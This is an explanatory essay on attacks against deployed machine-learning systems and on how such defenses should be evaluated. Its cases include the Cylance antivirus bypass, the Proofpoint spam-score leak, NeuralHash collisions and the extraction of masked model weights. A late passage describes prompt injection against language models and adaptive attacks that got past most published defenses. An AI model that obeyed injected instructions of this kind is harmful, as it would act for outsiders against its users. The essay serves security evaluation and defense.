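Cylance PROTECT is an antivirus product that uses a neural network to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. On 18 July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes a way to get most malware past it. The product stored its model as an encrypted file, but a program has to decrypt its model to use it, and according to the report, the key was readable in the product's code. The researchers didn't need the key at first, because they wrote a small program that called the product's own scoring function, which accepted the encrypted file and returned a score.

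Skylight Cyber learned from the code that the product measures 7,000 features of a file, many of them based on the text strings it contains. They also found a list of a few dozen program families for which Cylance had overridden the network's verdict, including a popular online game. They guessed that the network had also learned in training to treat the game's strings as a sign that a file was harmless, so they bought the game and appended its text to a well-known password-stealing tool. The tool's score rose from −852 to 999 on a scale from −1000 (malicious) to 1000 (harmless). The same trick worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the project took about a week, including the write-up.

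Cylance released a patch within three days. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model so that a few features could not dominate the score. Cylance's own tests had found that the bypass worked 50% of the time, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center, which coordinates reports of software flaws, expected that attackers could still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, and it did not expect an easy solution. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the original bypass still worked on the home edition.

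Proofpoint's email filter exposed its spam scores to outsiders. It wrote them into each message's header, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. If somebody wrote to an address that did not exist, a mail server behind the filter could return the message with the scores still in it. An outsider could therefore send test messages, collect the scores and train a surrogate, much as Papernot and colleagues had done with image classifiers. Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented this attack at a security conference in September 2019. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added the flaw to its public database of software vulnerabilities on 30 March 2020. The entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), states that an attacker can use the surrogate to write emails that get better scores.

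Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). It explained that the copied score was an intermediate value that did not directly decide whether to block a message, and that most customers also used a newer engine that scored messages separately for each recipient. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, but such updates stop an attacker only if emails designed for the old rules fail under the new ones, and the company gave no figures on that. The simplest way to stop the leak was to remove the scores from the header, which Proofpoint said had no effect on filtering.

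Apple's NeuralHash was a neural network that reduced a picture to a 96-bit string called a hash. In August 2021, Apple announced that it would use these hashes to compare photos uploaded to iCloud with known images of child sexual abuse. Less than two weeks later, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working reconstruction of the network. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reports that the network had been on iPhones since the previous December, among functions that Apple had not documented. According to OSnews, another user, Cory Cornelius, soon produced a collision, meaning two different pictures with the same hash.

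Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had made the algorithm available for researchers to check. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who expected the final version to have collisions too. But a collision alone could not get anybody accused, because an account needed 30 matches before Apple would look at it. A second, non-public hash on Apple's servers then checked the matches, and people reviewed what remained. Educated Guesswork's blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* answers "Not much" and quotes Apple as saying that it had chosen the second hash to reject pictures manipulated to cause false matches.

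Apple relied on two secrets, a key and a hidden design. According to Apple's security review, the phone held the list of known hashes only in encrypted form. Apple kept the key, which was short and separate from the design, as Kerckhoffs wanted. The other secret was the design of the second hash. Both secrets protected users from false accusations, but neither addressed the risk of missing prohibited pictures. If somebody alters a prohibited picture so that its NeuralHash no longer matches, the picture doesn't count toward the 30 matches and is never checked with the second hash. Because the network was public, an attacker could test such alterations on their own computer. Schneier (2021), in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, complained that Apple seemed to have considered the cryptography but not how adversaries would treat the system as a whole.

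In all three cases, the people who published the secret were researchers or hobbyists, not criminals. The cases are also a biased sample, because the news does not cover systems whose secrets stay hidden. They show that extraction can be quick and cheap, but not how often it happens.

### How well apps protect their models

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues (2021) examined 46,753 popular phone apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained machine learning models. About 600 of these (41%) did not protect their models at all, so anybody could copy them from the app's files. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the apps they tested that used encryption or other protection.

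They did this by running the app and searching the phone's memory after the app had decrypted its model, a technique they describe as unsophisticated. The models included some for recognizing faces, checking that a face belongs to a live person, and detecting malware, all of which attackers have obvious reasons to fool.

The figures are five years old, and some developers have probably improved their protection since. But encryption has the same weakness in the phone apps as in Cylance's product, because the attacker owns the device, which has to hold both the encrypted model and the key.

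### Masking the weights

Designers have tried to solve this problem with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the device's owner should not be able to read. It is usually too small and slow to run a large model, so many systems leave the most demanding computation, multiplying inputs X by weight matrices W, to the ordinary graphics chip. They give the chip a masked matrix W̃ instead of W. The chip returns X·W̃, and the trusted part removes the mask to get X·W. This saves time only if removing the mask takes much less work than the multiplication.

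Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the masks in seven published schemes are all special cases of

W̃ = (W + S + L) · D · Π.

The secret consists of four matrices, S, L, D and Π. S changes a small share of the entries. L changes all of them, but its columns are all combinations of the same few columns. D multiplies each column by a number, and Π reorders the columns.

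The weakness is that none of them hides a column's direction. Most owners start from a public model and train it a little further for their own task, so their columns still point in nearly the same directions as the public ones. Suppose a secret column is (3, 4) and D doubles it to (6, 8). The public model has the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (3.9, −3.1). The cosine similarity of (6, 8) is 0.9996 with the first and −0.03 with the second, so the attacker knows where the column belongs, wherever Π moved it. S alters too few entries to change the direction much.

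L takes more work to remove. Many schemes draw new masks every few rounds so that an attacker cannot collect observations under one key. However, W stays the same, so each new mask gives the attacker another view of it. Zhou and colleagues' Collapse attack compares four views to find the few directions that L occupies, then subtracts L. A scheme that never changed L would not give the attacker these extra views, so replacing the secret, though easy, helps the attacker here.

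Finally, the attacker trains the recovered model on a small set of examples, at most 1% of the original training data. Zhou and colleagues tested five published schemes and the general formula on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, three of them language models. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacker's copy for each starting point.

| Starting point of the copy | Accuracy (%) |
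|---|---|
| Masked weights, used as they are | 40–41 |
| Public model only (black-box baseline) | 62.5 |
| Masked weights after Collapse | 90.0–90.6 |
| True weights (white-box ceiling) | 91.1 |

For the published schemes, the recovered copies were 1.45 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.46 times for models with the true weights. Collapse closed at least 96% of the gap in every case. These numbers measure the copies' accuracy on their task, not how often adversarial examples computed on them fool the original models. Such examples would probably transfer very well because the copies' weights are so close to the true ones, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this. They ran each combination once and attacked the masking formulas, not complete products.

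They also propose a stronger mask that mixes the columns and rows with one another. On average, Collapse did no better against this mask than the black-box baseline did. But they did not adapt Collapse to the new mask, and they explicitly do not claim that the mask is secure in general.

### What trusted hardware adds

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, use much heavier masks. They multiply each weight matrix on both sides by random matrices that mix all of its rows and columns:

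W̃_i = Q_{i−1}⁻¹ · W_i · Q_i

The Q_i at the end of one layer cancels the Q_i⁻¹ at the start of the next, so the GPU can run the whole network on masked values. The trusted hardware acts only twice, to mask the input and unmask the result. Steps that are not matrix multiplications, such as ReLU, need extra masks and computation. Inference with Amulet takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as with an unprotected model, but running everything inside the trusted hardware takes 8 to 9 times as long as Amulet.

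Collapse should not work here, because these masks do not preserve the direction of a column. Mao and colleagues go further and offer a proof that the masked weights contain no information at all about the true ones. The proof treats one layer at a time, however, and neighbouring matrices share masks. In the attention block of a language model, the paper's formulas turn two weight matrices W_v and W_o into N⁻¹·W_v·S and S⁻¹·W_o·N. An attacker can multiply them:

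(N⁻¹·W_v·S) · (S⁻¹·W_o·N) = N⁻¹ · (W_v·W_o) · N

The result has the same eigenvalues (a set of numbers characteristic of a matrix) as W_v·W_o, so the masked weights together reveal something about the true ones. There are far too few eigenvalues to determine the weights, but an attacker might be able to use them to identify which public model the owner started from.

Amulet also depends on the trusted hardware. Mao and colleagues assume that nobody can read the hardware's protected memory, and they leave side channels, such as patterns of memory access, to other defenses. They tested Amulet on a laptop with Intel's SGX. Researchers had read SGX's protected memory in 2018 with an attack called Foreshadow. Intel has since dropped SGX from its consumer processors, so new laptops would need a different kind of trusted hardware.

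Even if all of this holds, Amulet is not designed to stop attacks that only use the model's answers. The device's owner can still send any number of inputs and see the labels. Trusted hardware can at best hide the weights from such an attacker, who can often fool the classifier with label queries alone.

### Do white-box tests describe real attackers?

In their evaluation guide, Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defenses against attackers who know how the defenses work. The main argument for also giving attackers the weights is that the result then does not depend on anything that might leak. Cylance's detector lost much of its protection in a week, without any change to the product, because somebody had examined its internals. A test that gave the attacker the model would not have become outdated this way, though a better attack could still have lowered the measured robustness.

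Critics of these tests argue that they measure something that rarely happens, though their complaints differ. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) mostly object to the rule that the attacker may make only tiny changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and a spammer can write an entirely new message. Other attackers can try ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, and a defense that lowers ordinary accuracy gives them more errors to choose from. Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to specify who the attackers are, what they want and what limits they really face. An evaluator could accept these objections and still give the attacker the model's weights.

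Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) study what attackers do in practice in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. One of their case studies covers a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The pages that gave the detector trouble used simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring the company's logo. They conclude that attackers choose methods that work and take few resources, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial examples low priority. They ask researchers to state the resources an attack requires as well as whether it is possible.

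Fenaux and colleagues call white-box attacks unrealistic against most real-world systems because companies usually guard their models' parameters closely. They count on rate limits to defend against query attacks. They grant that security should not rest on obscurity alone but observe that it often helps.

The claim that deployed systems keep their secrets has some merit for a model that never leaves its owner's servers. Nobody took Proofpoint's weights, and methods for extracting weights through queries cannot yet copy large classifiers. The claim is much weaker for models on customers' devices, since Sun and colleagues extracted many models from phone apps. The Proofpoint case also shows that an attacker without the weights may still get a usable copy. A rate limit has to cover every channel that reveals the system's answers, including returned emails.

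The evidence from real attacks covers only those that somebody noticed. Simple tricks are common partly because they still work. If defenders blocked them, some attackers would presumably switch to harder methods and others would give up, but we can't tell from today's attacks how many would switch.

The Cylance case supports both sides. Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the model, which is what the white-box side warns about, but its attack used text copied from a computer game and computed no gradients. An evaluator who gave the attacker the weights but allowed only small changes to a file's features might have missed this attack, because the appended text could be any length. Realistic limits on what the attacker could change mattered as much as realistic assumptions about what the attacker knew.

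White-box tests can also miss differences that matter to an operator. PubDef and an undefended model both score 0% when the attacker has the weights, although PubDef is far more robust to transfer attacks. The white-box result would not help an operator choose between them for a server that allows few queries.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025) describes black-box attacks as the most practical, because they use only the interfaces that ordinary users have. It says white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but recommends them for testing a system against the worst case and for evaluating defenses. It defines white-box knowledge to include the defense, so an attack designed without considering the defense isn't white-box, even if the attacker has the weights.

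The same dispute has reached language models, whose operators often keep their safety instructions and filters private. One threat is prompt injection, in which text hidden in an email or a web page gets the model to follow an outsider's instructions. In *Meta SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) point out that the companies with the strongest models build in defenses against this but do not publish them, so other researchers cannot study or improve them. They therefore released a defended model with its weights and training method. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed why outside testing matters. They adapted their attacks to twelve published defenses against prompt injection and similar misuse, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had not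 included an attacker who responded to the defense. Some of the new attacks used only the model's answers, so hiding the weights would not have stopped them.

### What to publish and what to assume

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what an operator should publish with what an evaluator should assume. Fenaux and colleagues found that disclosure helps attackers slightly. That gives operators a reason to disclose less, but it doesn't justify evaluators assuming that attackers don't know the secret. Leaks are a reason to test a defense with its secret exposed, but they don't give operators a reason to publish it.

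An operator has to decide separately for each item whether to keep it secret. Detailed scores in email headers and log files are easy to withhold and useful to attackers. The weights of a model that runs on a server are also worth keeping private, as long as nobody relies on their staying secret. But publishing the general design lets outsiders review it, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Cylance's network treated strings from a computer game as evidence that a file was safe, and customers had no way of knowing this until outsiders reverse-engineered the product.

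How outsiders should report such a mistake is a separate question. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticizes Skylight Cyber for publishing without first telling Cylance, as most researchers would have done. Advance notice would have given Cylance time to prepare its patch before attackers could read about the flaw, without requiring the design to be secret or the flaw to stay secret permanently.

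An evaluator should base assumptions about the attacker on how the system will be used. If customers will have copies of the model, the test has to include an attacker who has extracted it. If the model stays on a server, it is useful to test attackers both with and without the weights, as in the game for keyed classifiers. An evaluator can run both tests on a private system, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

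Apple let researchers inspect one of the system's two hashes and withheld the other. Outsiders found collisions in the public hash before the system was in use, when Apple could still change it. They could not test the private hash, however good it may have been. Apple abandoned the project in December 2022.
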